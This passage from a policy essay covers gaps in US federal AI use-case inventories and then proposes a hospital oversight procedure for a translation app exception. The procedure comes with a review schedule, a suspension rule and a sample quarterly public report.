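An agency could fall short of the requirements without adding to the small number of waivers. FedScoop found that NASA described its one high-impact system as having proper safeguards, although the agency's inventory showed that the independent review was unfinished. Five departments, including Justice and Homeland Security, had not posted updated inventories. The public was therefore missing information about one of the government's most controversial systems, Mobile Fortify, an app that Homeland Security uses to identify people from photographs its agents take.

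Other gaps are permanent or harder to notice. The inventory excludes the Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies. Some agencies do not give each system a lasting identification number, so when a system disappears from the list, readers can't tell whether it was shut down or renamed. The Department of Veterans Affairs, which has more high-impact uses than any other agency, published less detail about its safeguards in the 2025 inventory than it had the year before. OMB could close some of these gaps by requiring agencies to publish each reclassification, the reason for it, and the name of the office that approved it.

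### A review procedure

A hospital could have its translation app exception reviewed by someone who works in patient safety and does not manage the interpreters or their budget. The reviews could follow this schedule.

| When | Who acts | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Every month | Reviewer | Updates the chart, checks a sample of uses, and looks for unrecorded ones |
| Within 14 days of a signal | Chief operating officer | Chooses a response in writing and sets a date for checking whether it worked |
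| Every quarter | Hospital board | Discusses the figures and publishes them |
| Every year | Outside reviewer | Repeats some of the checks, compares the app supplier's logs, and publishes the findings |

The monthly check is necessary because outside reviews are slow. Britain's Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation (2026), for example, published the annual report on 2024 more than a year after that year ended. A report that late is still useful for deciding whether to change a law, but a hospital can't wait that long to discover that staff have stopped calling interpreters.

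The reviewer should be able to suspend ordinary use of the exception without anyone's permission, and must do so when the rate reaches 6%. Only the board should lift the suspension, after it has read the reviewer's reasons and published its own. If the board doesn't reach a decision, the suspension continues. A mistaken suspension would cause some delay and higher phone bills, but staff could still use the app for patients in immediate danger.

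The quarterly publication can be short. For example:

*From July to September, 3,000 appointments needed an interpreter, and another 400 fell under standing exemptions. Staff recorded 105 uses of the app (3.5%), and we estimate that about 30 more went unrecorded. In 18 of the 60 uses we checked, an interpreter was free. The app now asks for the reference number of an unanswered call. We are also adding two interpreters at night and will report on both changes in January.*

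A reader can calculate from this that the true rate was about 4.5%, check whether exemptions have grown since the last report, and look in January for the promised results. For secret systems, an organisation can publish the totals and show the individual records to an outside body with security clearance, much as Congress now receives notices of weapons waivers. That body should have to reply in writing by a set date; Congress never had to reply to the reports on secret searches.

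A small clinic may have no board and too little money to hire an outside reviewer. It could exchange reviewers with another clinic for a day each year, and let its owner lift a suspension only after the visiting reviewer has seen the records.
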